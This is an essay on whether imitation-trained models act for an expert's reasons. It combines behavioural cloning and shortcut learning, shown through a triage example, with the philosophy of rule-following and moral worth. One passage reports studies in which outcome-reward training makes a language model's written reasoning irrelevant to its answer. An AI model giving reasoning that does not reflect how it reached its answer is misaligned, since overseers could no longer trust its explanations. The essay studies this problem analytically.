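# Copying an Expert's Actions and Following a Rule: Whether an Imitating Model Grasps the Reasons

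## What imitation learning copies, and what it means to follow a rule

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a computer model by example. Engineers collect records of what a competent agent, called the expert, did in various situations and train the model to do the same. The expert is usually a person but can be another program. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the approach back to the late 1980s and to systems such as ALVINN, which turned camera images of a road directly into steering commands. Engineers have since used imitation learning in robotics, video games, medical treatment decisions and text generation.

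A model trained by imitation can learn to do what an expert does without doing it for the expert's reasons. Philosophers have long worried about a similar difference between people who follow a rule and people whose behaviour merely fits it. The nature of rule-following and what the training copies both help determine what such a model lacks, and whether that matters if its behaviour is right.

### The training objective

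Imagine a hospital triage nurse who sends some patients to urgent care because their blood oxygen is low, and sends the rest to the waiting room. The hospital has 1,000 records, each listing a patient's oxygen reading, age, complaint and manner of arrival, along with the nurse's choice. The nurse sent 200 patients with low oxygen to urgent care and 800 with normal oxygen to the waiting room. All 200 urgent patients happened to arrive by ambulance, and all 800 others walked in.

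Each record is a demonstration, a pair of a situation *s* and the expert's action *a*. The model is a function with many adjustable parameters, written θ. Given a situation *s*, it assigns each available action *a* a probability, p(a | s; θ). Before training, it might assign about 0.5 each to urgent care and the waiting room for every patient.

Training then goes through the records. For each one, the procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the action the nurse actually took, and counts the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The total over N records is

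L(θ) = −[log p(a₁ | s₁; θ) + log p(a₂ | s₂; θ) + … + log p(a_N | s_N; θ)]

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.01 when the model gives the nurse's choice a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the total penalty. This simplest form of imitation learning is called behavioural cloning.

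Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that minimising the average penalty has the same solutions as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's choices and the model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect learner would therefore take each action as often as the expert does in each situation.

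The formula contains situations, actions and parameters, but no term for why the nurse acted. The oxygen reading is one entry in *s*, and nothing marks it as the entry the nurse used. A colleague who never looked at the oxygen reading and sent everyone who arrived by ambulance to urgent care would have produced the same 1,000 records. Every term in the sum would then be the same, and so would the trained model.

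Two models can also fit the records equally well while using different features. One might give urgent care a probability of 0.99 when oxygen is low and 0.01 when it is normal. Another might ignore oxygen and give the same probabilities for ambulance arrivals and walk-ins, respectively. Both have a total penalty of about 10.05 on the 1,000 records. Which one training produces depends on factors outside the records, such as the model's design and how easily it can pick out each feature.

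Then a patient with a blood oxygen of 85 per cent walks in. The oxygen model gives urgent care a probability of 0.99, but the ambulance model gives it 0.01 and sends the patient to the waiting room. The ambulance model would also send a patient with a broken wrist and normal oxygen to urgent care if they came by ambulance. Until that day it had matched the nurse on every observed case, but not on the nurse's grounds, which might be called apparent expertise. Arrival by ambulance was a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training cases but did not make it right. It is still real evidence of urgency, because people call ambulances for the very sick.

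Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of the field, tries to infer the expert's motives. It looks for a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes or actions) that would explain the expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe ordinary imitation as concerned with "how" an expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning as concerned with "why". But both methods work from the same kind of records, and even correct records may not show the expert's reason, as in the example of the nurse and the colleague.

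### The same form in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often prompts with good answers. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the capital of the United States and the expert's response is "Washington, DC". The prompt corresponds to the situation and the whole response to the action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss as the negative sum of log p(response | prompt) over the examples, which is the triage formula with different symbols. Zeng and colleagues present the procedure under the heading of behavioural cloning.

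Engineers also train models on experts' written reasons, but these become more text for the model to reproduce. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on programs that operate websites, uses full responses, including the reasoning, as training targets. It notes that every token in the target carries the same weight, whether it belongs to the executed action or to filler in the reasoning. A triage model could therefore learn to write "oxygen is low" before "urgent care" while its choice still depended on the ambulance. The training objective allows this but does not make it likely.

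Reinforcement learning works differently, since the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each, with no expert's answer to copy. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, the score often has the form that *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out:

R = R_w + (R_c − R_w) × 1[the response is correct]

The last factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. R_c, the reward for a correct response, is typically 1, and R_w, the reward for a wrong one, is 0 or −1. A response counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so a response with muddled reasoning can still receive the full reward.

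*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for correct final answers scored far lower on a mathematics competition when its reasoning was marked as well as its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 40 reasoning tasks, cut off its written reasoning at successive points, and measured how much its answer changed. Training improved overall accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks it made the answer depend less on the reasoning. On 18 tasks the dependence ended close to zero, which suggests that the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing any reasoning.

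Yu and colleagues also found a remedy by adding one reward for answers that depend on the written reasoning and another for reasoning complete enough to lead an outside checker to the answer. Both properties improved, and accuracy held up. An objective can therefore include a term for how the model gets to its answer, although the standard ones don't.

### Favouring reasons and operative reasons

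So far "the nurse's reason" has covered two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes "normative" reasons from "motivating" reasons. Plainer names for these are favouring reasons and operative reasons. A favouring reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it, while an operative reason is the consideration an agent acted on.

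The entry's example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for the Chancellor to introduce it. An honest Chancellor may introduce it for that reason, in which case the same fact both favours the tax and motivates the Chancellor. A corrupt Chancellor introduces the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity still favours the tax, but she did not act for that reason, and nobody could tell this from reading the tax law.

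In the triage case, low oxygen is a reason to give urgent care, and the nurse acts for that reason. The colleague does the right thing for the same 200 patients, but bases the decisions on whether they arrived by ambulance.

The encyclopedia entry allows for reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating the agent. For example, lack of sleep may explain why a nurse snapped at someone, even though the nurse did not treat it as a reason to snap. The ambulance entry in the record certainly explains the model's output, but philosophers disagree about whether a model can also have operative reasons, that is, whether it can act on a consideration in the way a nurse does.

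### Accordance, following, and Wittgenstein's pupil

Someone acts in accordance with the rule "send patients with low oxygen to urgent care" if they do what it requires for any reason, but they follow the rule only if they do so because the rule requires it. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024) describes rule-following as a group of cases in which people seem both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general. The rule has to guide the particular act and also set the standard by which that act is right or wrong.

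In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein distinguishes a process that *involves* a rule from one that merely accords with it. A teacher writes 1 2 3 4 and asks for the squares, and the pupil writes 1 4 9 16. The answer accords with the rule of squaring, but also with any number of other rules. One such rule is n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4). The added product is zero for the first four numbers and 24 for the fifth, so this rule continues with 49 where squaring gives 25. For Wittgenstein, a process involves a rule when the expression of the rule forms part of the process, as when the pupil writes down the formula for squaring and works from it.

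Wittgenstein makes a similar distinction about teaching. Teaching can be a drill that causes the later behaviour, as when an electrician connects a switch to a bulb, or it can supply a rule that the learner then uses, as when a chess player looks up each move in a table. Training that lowers a penalty looks like drill, but the resulting mechanism might still contain something that functions like the table.

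The best-known case comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 143 a teacher wants a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. At first the pupil copies, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand, and then he has to continue alone. He may make random mistakes, or he may make a systematic one, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. Suppose he stops making these mistakes and continues as the teacher would. In section 145 Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must get before anyone may say that he has mastered the system, and answers that no one can state a limit.

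By section 185, the pupil has learned to obey orders such as "add 2", and the teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because they fit what he did. He naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000".

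Up to 1000, the pupil is like the ambulance model. All his answers are correct, at least two rules fit them, and only a new case shows which disposition he had. But the pupil extends the same examples differently from his teacher, rather than relying, as the model did, on a second feature that happened to go with the right answers. He may well be following a rule too, though not the teacher's.

It is also hard to say what makes 1002 the right next number. Appealing to what the teacher meant does not settle it. Section 186 points out that the teacher did not have that step in mind when giving the order, let alone the step from 100034 to 100036, and that what follows from the general instruction is exactly what is in dispute. The teacher, too, has worked through only finitely many examples. For Wright (2007), following a rule requires the learner to accept the guidance of one specific rule,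 even though everything the learner has so far said, thought or done is consistent with many rules that diverge later. Saul Kripke pushed the difficulty further with an invented operation, "quus", and questioned whether there is any fact about which rule a person means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts. On Ginsborg's reading in *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), the ability to go on from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 is more basic than the grasp of "add 2" and helps to explain it, so the pupil's mistake is not fundamentally a failure to obey a rule.

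The nurse has also seen only finitely many patients. Suppose a better model sends the walk-in patient to urgent care and agrees with the nurse about every patient after that. Some philosophers would still deny that it acts as an expert unless it acts for the reason that makes urgent care right, which is the low oxygen. Others think one way of continuing can be right and another wrong only within a shared practice, where people train and correct one another, so they would look beyond the model to that practice. A third group would accept the model if it succeeded reliably across the cases it could meet, however it did so. A fourth group thinks the inner process decides whether a model follows the rule, so two models with identical answers could differ in this respect if one worked from the oxygen reading and the other from an enormous stored list of patients.

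## The view that action is expert only when done for the right reasons

Plato, Aristotle and Kant are the classic sources for the demand that an expert act for the right reasons. All three describe people who do the correct thing but still lack something, though they differ about what is missing. Some of what they ask of a person does not make sense as a requirement on a machine that sorts patients.

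### Plato's guide, doctor and cook

Near the end of Plato's *Meno*, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. He says the second guide is just as good as the first, as long as that opinion is correct.

Meno objects that people with knowledge always succeed, while people with right opinion succeed only sometimes. Socrates points out that anyone whose opinion is always right will always succeed. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion.

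Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could supposedly move. An untied statue isn't worth much because it runs away. True opinions do good while they stay, but they slip out of the mind unless their owner ties them down by what Lamb translates as "causal reasoning". The translation Haslanger gives students in *Text Analysis Presentation* has "an account of the reason why". Once tied down, a true opinion becomes knowledge and stays in the mind.

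Plato concedes a good deal to the imitator, since on any one trip the guide with a correct opinion loses nothing by not knowing why the road is the right one. A trained model's parameters also stay the same until somebody retrains it, so its opinions cannot run away in the sense of being forgotten. Plato's argument applies to a model only if staying put means more than remembering. Suppose a flood destroys a bridge on the Larissa road. A guide who knows the country can work out another route, but a guide with only a correct opinion about that road has no basis for choosing one.

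Socrates suggests another advantage of knowledge, which is that people who have it can pass on their ability to others. Statesmen such as Themistocles led Athens well but could not do this, he says, because they worked from good opinion rather than knowledge. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things but know nothing about what they say.

Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. Lamb, 1925) is harsher. At 465a Socrates denies that cookery is an art and calls it a "habitude" (other translators say "knack"), because the cook cannot give an account of the things he uses or say what causes their effects. At 501a Plato contrasts cookery with medicine. The doctor has investigated the patient's nature and the cause of the treatment and can give an account of both, while the cook relies on routine and on a memory of what usually happens.

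A model fitted to 1,000 triage records can fairly be described as a memory of what usually happens. Socrates also complains that cooks aim at pleasure and ignore what is good for the body, but this applies less easily to the model, because the records come from a nurse who was trying to help patients. His complaint that cooks lack an account of the reasons for what they do still applies. If that account had to be in words, many human experts would fail too, because they cannot state their reasons. A defender of the view should therefore ask for something other than a good explanation.

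### Aristotle's writer and Kant's merchant

In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just actions. In chapter 4 he considers the puzzle that people who do just actions seem to be just already, as people who write grammatically seem to know grammar already. He replies that someone can write grammatically by chance or by following another person's instructions, and that a writer knows grammar only when he writes from his own knowledge of it.

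Following instructions is a more interesting case than chance, which would hardly produce page after page of correct Greek. Someone who took dictation from a grammarian could do so with perfect reliability, but on Aristotle's account would still not know grammar.

Aristotle holds that virtue requires more than skill does. To act justly, a person must have knowledge, choose the action for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. He says only the knowledge matters for skills, because what a skill produces has its goodness in itself. A nurse who works only for the salary can be superb at triage. So if triage is a skill, the objection to an imitating model has to be that it lacks knowledge, and its lack of noble motives is irrelevant.

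Aristotle is also more favorable to imitation than this chapter suggests. In chapter 1 of the same book, he says that people become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and become just in the same way. A beginner therefore does the right things before having the knowledge or the character. But he adds that playing the lyre also produces bad lyre-players, so learners need teachers. A critic who relies on Aristotle would have to show that a model trained on demonstrations stays a beginner.

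Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy as cheaply as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant says this does not show that he acted from duty or principles of honesty, since his own advantage required it.

Kant has two complaints about conduct like this. The first, in the preface, is that conformity to the moral law on any other ground is "only contingent and precarious", because that ground will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. This is a prediction about behaviour, and a merchant who could secretly overcharge a child might well do so. The second complaint concerns true moral worth, which Kant denies even to someone who helps people out of delight in their happiness, because the principle behind the help has no moral content. Only the second complaint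 would apply to a copier that never went wrong.

### The modern debate on moral worth

In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. Two people might give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant advised it. They deserve different amounts of praise even though their gifts are equally desirable. Haas and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between moral performance and moral competence in language models.

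Arpaly asks why the honesty of Kant's merchant, whom she calls a grocer, seems accidental. She thinks the unreliability of the profit motive can't be the whole explanation, because his honesty would still seem accidental in a world where an invisible hand made that motive reliably produce right actions. She compares him with someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superior novel, although what attracts this reader has nothing to do with what makes the book good.

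Arpaly holds that a person earns praise for a right action by doing it for "the reasons making it right". Markovits (2010) defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. As Fearnley quotes her, an action is morally worthy if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it.

Other philosophers think the agent must be concerned with rightness itself. Cunningham lists Barbara Herman, Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King as defenders of this position. Sliwa requires that the agent want to do what is right and know that the action is right. Johnson King requires that the agent be trying to act rightly, so that the agent does the right thing deliberately. One argument for these requirements is that someone who responds to a right-making feature can still seem to act rightly by luck. Someone who helps a friend because the friend is in need does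 the right thing, but might also have driven a getaway car if the friend had needed that.

Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, defends the right-reasons view against this charge by appealing to conditional reasons. A friend's need might be a reason to help only if the help harms nobody, and someone who responded to the need as that kind of reason would not have driven the car. *One Desire Too Many* also concludes that the argument from accident does not support making a desire for rightness part of virtue. It suggests that some of these worries assume one side of a separate dispute about whether the right action depends on all the facts or on the agent's perspective.

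Arpaly gives a counterexample to the idea that wanting to do right is enough for moral worth. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that he should not kill her, but her being Jewish is not the reason. Sliwa's knowledge requirement handles Ron fairly well, since a belief that rests on such a principle hardly counts as knowledge. Arpaly allows that a desire to do right, together with moral knowledge, may be sufficient for moral worth, but she denies that it is necessary. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn.

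In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes, as his society has taught him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to report him. When the opportunity comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and bad. If he acted from mere squeamishness, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads him, he did something good by accident. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck's time on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. On this reading, he protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is what makes protecting him right.

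On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves praise. His action lacks moral worth by the standards of Sliwa and Johnson King, because he thinks he is doing wrong and neither knows that his action is right nor is trying to do right. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, an interview about her book on praiseworthiness, Johnson King (2025) now holds that people are praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. They can earn "extra credit" by acting on that caring when they deliberately do good things. This seems to allow praise for what Huck cares about without giving him the extra credit.

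The disagreement matters for models because Arpaly's standard doesn't require an agent to have a concept of rightness or to know its own reasons. A triage model that responded to oxygen would at least be a candidate for acting for the right reasons. But Arpaly also says that Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted from something like the human fondness for animals with big eyes, because he would not have been acting for reasons at all. A model with a single link from an oxygen reading to a single output looks more like that instinct than like Huck's perception of Jim, which draws on Jim's speech, knowledge and superstitions and leads Huck, to his own surprise, to apologise to Jim.

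### Understanding why as a list of abilities

Alison Hills's 2016 account is one way to describe what more than a single link would involve. In her view, understanding why something is so means grasping how it depends on its reason, and grasping this means having it under one's control. She explains this control in terms of abilities.

Take a patient who needs urgent care because too little oxygen is reaching her organs. Someone who understands why she needs it can generally:

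- follow another person's explanation of why she needs it;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that she needs urgent care on learning that her organs are short of oxygen;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case;
- give the right explanation on learning that she needs urgent care;
- give the right explanation in a similar case.

Similar cases are the most revealing. A patient might arrive from a house fire with carbon monoxide in her blood. The usual clip-on finger sensor cannot tell blood carrying carbon monoxide from blood carrying oxygen, so the reading may be normal while her organs are starved of oxygen. A nurse who knows this, and knows why low readings are dangerous, will send her to urgent care, while a nurse who has only learned to act on low readings will send her to the waiting room.

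Hills's list of abilities includes no special feeling or hidden act of insight, so her account is far easier to apply to a model than Plato's talk of tying down. It also means that learning from examples does not by itself rule out understanding in a model. The abilities to explain must be assessed with care, however, because a model's written reasons may have no bearing on its decision. The explanations would be more convincing evidence of understanding if they and the decisions changed together as the facts changed.

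### The argument against the imitator

The case against the imitator can now be set out in steps.

1. An action shows expertise only if it is no accident that the agent got it right.
2. It is no accident that the agent got it right only if the agent acted for the considerations that make the action right.
3. A model trained to match an expert's actions does not act for those considerations.
4. So the model's actions do not show expertise, even if they are all correct.

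The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "accident" means the same thing throughout.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since nobody becomes an expert by guessing correctly, even ten times. However, much of the support for it comes from writing about moral praise, which attaches to single actions more readily than expertise does. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, identifies two common intuitions about moral worth. One is that a praiseworthy action is never accidentally right. The other is that what a person would have done in other circumstances does not determine the worth of what she actually did. Isserow argues that neither Kantians nor their rivals can adequately accommodate both, because an action is non-accidentally right only if the person would also do right across a range of circumstances. Expertise raises less of a conflict, since a nurse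 who sorts one patient correctly but would have got the next ten wrong is not an expert, whatever credit she deserves for the one.

That is a problem for premise 2. If a guess is accidental because the guesser could easily have been wrong, then a copier that is right about thousands of patients, and would be right about thousands more, does not succeed by accident. The nurse's reasons would add nothing to its reliability. Arpaly can reply that the grocer under the invisible hand is reliable too, and that his honesty still seems accidental. But she is then using "accidental" in a different sense, to mean a mismatch between why he acted and what made the action right. In that sense premise 2 is close to true by definition, and someone who thinks reliability is enough will no longer accept premise 1.

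A defender could say explicitly that an action is expert only if the fact that makes it right also helps explain why the agent did it. But the copier meets this condition indirectly, since the nurse acted because oxygen was low, and the nurse's choices shaped the model. Even the grocer meets it indirectly, since customers avoid a cheating shop partly because cheating is unfair. The defender must therefore require a direct connection and explain why directness matters. The best answer is probably that indirect connections fail more easily, as when customers don't notice the cheating, but that is again a point about reliability. Some defenders of the right-reasons view have moved in this direction. Fearnley urges them to include counterfactuals, which are claims about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Cunningham ties moral credit to knowing how to respond to reasons.

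Premise 3 goes beyond what is known about imitation learning. Although the training objective leaves out the nurse's reasons, the trained model may still respond to them, as the oxygen model perhaps does and the ambulance model plainly does not. It is also unclear which fact counts as the right reason. Markovits finds that her account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism (the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being), so it matters what one thinks makes an action right. In triage, strictly speaking, the danger to the patient makes urgent care right, and a number on a monitor is only a sign of that danger. The nurse works from signs too, but the house-fire patient shows that her advantage lies in knowing what they indicate. Whether a model can learn this from demonstrations is partly an empirical question.

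### Copying as a reason of its own

People often have a good reason to do something that is not the reason it is right. A patient who takes an antibiotic because the doctor prescribed it has a strong reason to take it, but it is the right treatment because of the infection. A nurse in his first week who copies a senior colleague is in the same position, and would probably do worse if he relied on his own judgement.

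So a copier may act for a favouring reason, which is that the expert does it. The new nurse may also satisfy Sliwa's requirements, since he wants to do right and can learn what is right by being told. Hills would say that he can know that the patient needs urgent care without understanding why. His case would be a strong counterexample to premise 2 if the premise were about moral credit. It is weaker against a claim about expertise, because nobody would call the new nurse an expert at triage. Like Aristotle's writer taking dictation, he gets his correct answers from someone else's expertise.

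The triage model probably does not defer to anyone. Its inputs do not include what the nurse would do, so it can hardly treat that as a reason. The engineers deferred to the nurse when they chose her records as its training data. A language model comes closer to deferring when it is asked what an expert would do, or when it can consult one.

The main reply to the appeal to deference is that deference fails when the expert is absent or the case is new. Suppose the new nurse is alone at night when the patient from the house fire arrives. He has seen his colleague send patients with low readings to urgent care and those with normal readings to the waiting room, and this patient's reading is normal. To work out what she would do, he has to consider what she would notice and why it would matter to her, so he is using her reasons and not just copying her choices.

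Similarly, a model that matches the nurse in cases unlike any in its records must respond to what she responds to, or to something that still accompanies it in those cases. The more widely a copier succeeds, the harder it is to believe premise 3, that it does not act for the expert's reasons. A copier that looked up patients in an enormous stored list of answers would be an exception, since it could succeed with every patient on the list without acting for those reasons.

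This is a good reply to the cases of the new nurse and the ambulance model. It doesn't apply to a copier that never fails, and experts also fail in new cases. A nurse who had never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, would trust the sensor. The only objection left to a copier that always succeeds is Arpaly's point about the *Lolita* reader, which matters a great deal for praise but much less to a patient who needs oxygen. But a hospital has to choose a model before seeing every case. If the hospital knew that a model responded to oxygen for the same reason as the nurse, it would have grounds to trust the model with patients unlike those in the records, and a perfect score on those records would not give it the same grounds.

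## The view that following a rule means taking part in a shared practice

The right-reasons view assumes there is a fact about which consideration the nurse acts on. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what such a fact could be, and his argument raises the same problem for the nurse as for the ambulance model. Kripke presents it as an argument he found in Wittgenstein, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes his warning that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording. Some philosophers have concluded from the argument, or from the passages in Wittgenstein it draws on, that nobody can follow a rule entirely alone. In their view, following a rule means belonging to a practice in which people train, check and correct one another, and a model that only matches the right answers does not belong to one.

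### Plus and quus

In the version that Verheggen gives in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His claim is that she has never used "+" to mean addition, and has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

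x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every answer she has given fits both functions. If she meant quus all along, 5 agrees with her past use of the sign, and 125 is a mistake.

The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. He lets her cite any fact, including her private thoughts, and assumes that her memory is perfect. So he is asking what her meaning addition consisted in, not how she knows that she meant it. Whatever she cites must also show that 125 is the answer she *ought* to give to stay faithful to what she meant, not just predict that she will give it.

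Her past answers fit both hypotheses, so they can't show which is true. She might appeal to the instructions she learned. To add 68 and 57, she counts out 68 marbles, counts out another 57, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". She has only ever joined small heaps, so perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the joined heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She could explain "count" with a further rule, but he can reinterpret that rule too, and so on without end.

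Mental images don't determine what a word means either. Suppose a person pictures a green patch whenever she uses the word "green". The picture doesn't settle which later objects resemble it in the right way. Someone could picture the same patch and mean "grue", a word that applies, say, to green things until the year 2100 and to blue things afterwards.

Saying that addition is the simpler hypothesis does not answer the sceptic. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any such fact here. Similarly, a training procedure might favour addition over quus because addition is simpler, which would explain why a model answers 125, but not why 5 would be wrong. Kripke also rejects the idea that a person's dispositions fix what she means, in part because people are disposed to make mistakes.

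One could still insist that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that does not consist in anything else. Kripke calls this "desperate", because a finite mind would have to contain the right answer for every pair of numbers. Wright (1984) replies with the example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a landowner who intends to prosecute all trespassers. The intention covers any number of people and occasions he has never thought about, yet nobody finds it mysterious that he has it or that he knows he has it. This is probably the best direct answer to the sceptic, although it relies on what the sceptic wanted explained. Wright accepts that he has yet to explain how people know their own intentions.

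### Kripke's answer, and communities that err

In his own solution, Kripke concedes to the sceptic that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition. He asks instead when other people are justified in saying that she does, and how saying so is useful to them. They are justified when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. To show the use, Kripke imagines a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. Shopping depends on this kind of agreement, and if the customer began to give bizarre answers to simple sums, the grocer would no longer be justified in saying that the two of them meant the same thing.

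Checks by other people also make it possible for someone to be mistaken. A woman who had always lived alone could only go by what seemed right to her, and Kripke concludes that if we consider her in isolation, the idea of a rule guiding her has no content. If she lived among other people, they could reject an answer that seemed right to her.

A triage model could pass this test easily. If its choices agree with those of the nurses on a ward in enough cases, the nurses have much the same grounds for saying that it follows their rule as they have for saying so of each other. The ambulance model would pass until it misjudged its first walk-in patient with low oxygen, and the nurses would then stop saying that it follows their rule. Kripke's account describes both decisions well, but it would not have helped the nurses predict the failure. Anyone who wants to exclude models from rule-following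 must therefore require more than agreement.

The more familiar objection is that a whole community can be wrong. European doctors bled feverish patients for centuries, and they trained and corrected one another in how to do it. Simon Blackburn argues that the community is in the same position as the individual, since whatever seems right to the community is right. Its members have also done only finitely many sums together, and all their answers would fit a function that matched addition for every pair of numbers small enough for anyone to add and gave 5 for the rest. This is a serious problem for Kripke because, as Wright points out, his interpretation depends on the community not being in the individual's predicament.

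Kripke can reply that he describes a practice and never defines the right answer as the one most people would give. In that practice, people treat agreed answers as open to correction, for example by redoing a sum or running a trial of a treatment. Doctors bled patients to cure them, and that aim gave later doctors grounds for calling bloodletting a mistake. So a shared practice can include standards that all its members fail to meet.

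This deals with the doctors but not with a community that would keep agreeing on the same wrong sum however often it checked. Kripke has to say that nothing makes such people wrong, and on this point Blackburn's objection seems right. Triage is not much like that. Nurses who all trust the finger sensor, even for patients from a house fire, will eventually notice that some patients with normal readings collapse. The nurses learn of their error from the patients' condition, and their agreement with one another only delays the discovery.

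### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any course of action can be made to accord with a rule. Kripke treats this as the central problem of the book. Several critics complain that Kripke neglects what comes next, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. Wittgenstein says there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. He had already said in section 198 that an interpretation "hangs in the air" along with whatever it interprets and cannot support it.

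John McDowell rejects an assumption he finds in the sceptic's argument, that understanding a rule means attaching an interpretation to some words or signs. Anyone who accepts this must either add interpretations for ever or imagine one that cannot itself be interpreted. Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. A walker who has grown up with signposts sees one pointing right and turns right, without first ruling out the theory that signposts point from the tip of the arrow to its tail. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, likewise concludes that the rule settles where to go without needing an interpretation.

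The sceptic might ask how the walker differs from a ball that rolls to the right because the ground slopes that way. McDowell answers that her training introduced her to the custom of using signposts to find one's way. Without that custom, it would make no sense to say that she was following a signpost. He takes meaning for granted and refuses the sceptic's demand to build it out of something else. It is hard to see why understanding should depend on a final interpretation, since nobody could give one, though some readers will feel cheated by his refusal.

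Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker agree with McDowell that grasping a rule need not involve interpreting it, and they criticize Kripke's sceptic even more harshly than he does, calling the sceptic's position "conceptual nihilism". But they disagree with McDowell about the role of the community, because they read Wittgenstein's "practice" as something a person does regularly and on many occasions, which they think does not require many people.

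Their standard case is a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since birth. Suppose he cuts a notch in a post every morning and ties a knot in a rope at every full moon. One day he counts 40 notches since the last knot, far more than usual, and realises that he missed a full moon behind the clouds, so the record that had seemed correct to him was wrong. Blackburn similarly suggests that Crusoe can interact with his past self through the signs he has left.

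Kripke allows that we can say Crusoe follows rules, but thinks that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him. This explains why we say it, but not Crusoe's correction of the rope, which he made long before any of us arrived. The sceptic's question about what Crusoe means by "full moon" applies to a whole village too. Crusoe's case therefore seems to defeat the claim that a rule-follower needs companions, but not the weaker claim that following a rule requires some practice of checking and correcting, which one person could carry on alone. If such a practice is enough, whether a model can catch its own mistakes matters more than whether it has companions.

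Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss do not think that speaking a language involves following rules. They argue that the later Wittgenstein saw only an analogy between meaning and rules, and thought that use fixes what words mean. Child replies that meaning can depend on both rules and use. Chess, for example, is the game it is because of its rules, but it has those rules only because people play by them. If Glüer and Wikforss are right, showing that a language model follows no rules would not show that its words lack meaning.

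### Training before explanation

If explanations always need further explanations, people must learn their first rules in some other way. Wittgenstein says they learn them by training. Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, points out that German speakers ordinarily use Wittgenstein's word for this training, *Abrichtung*, for animals. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein says he means training by example, reward and punishment, as people train an animal. A teacher who points at an apple and says "apple" is not yet explaining the word, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called.

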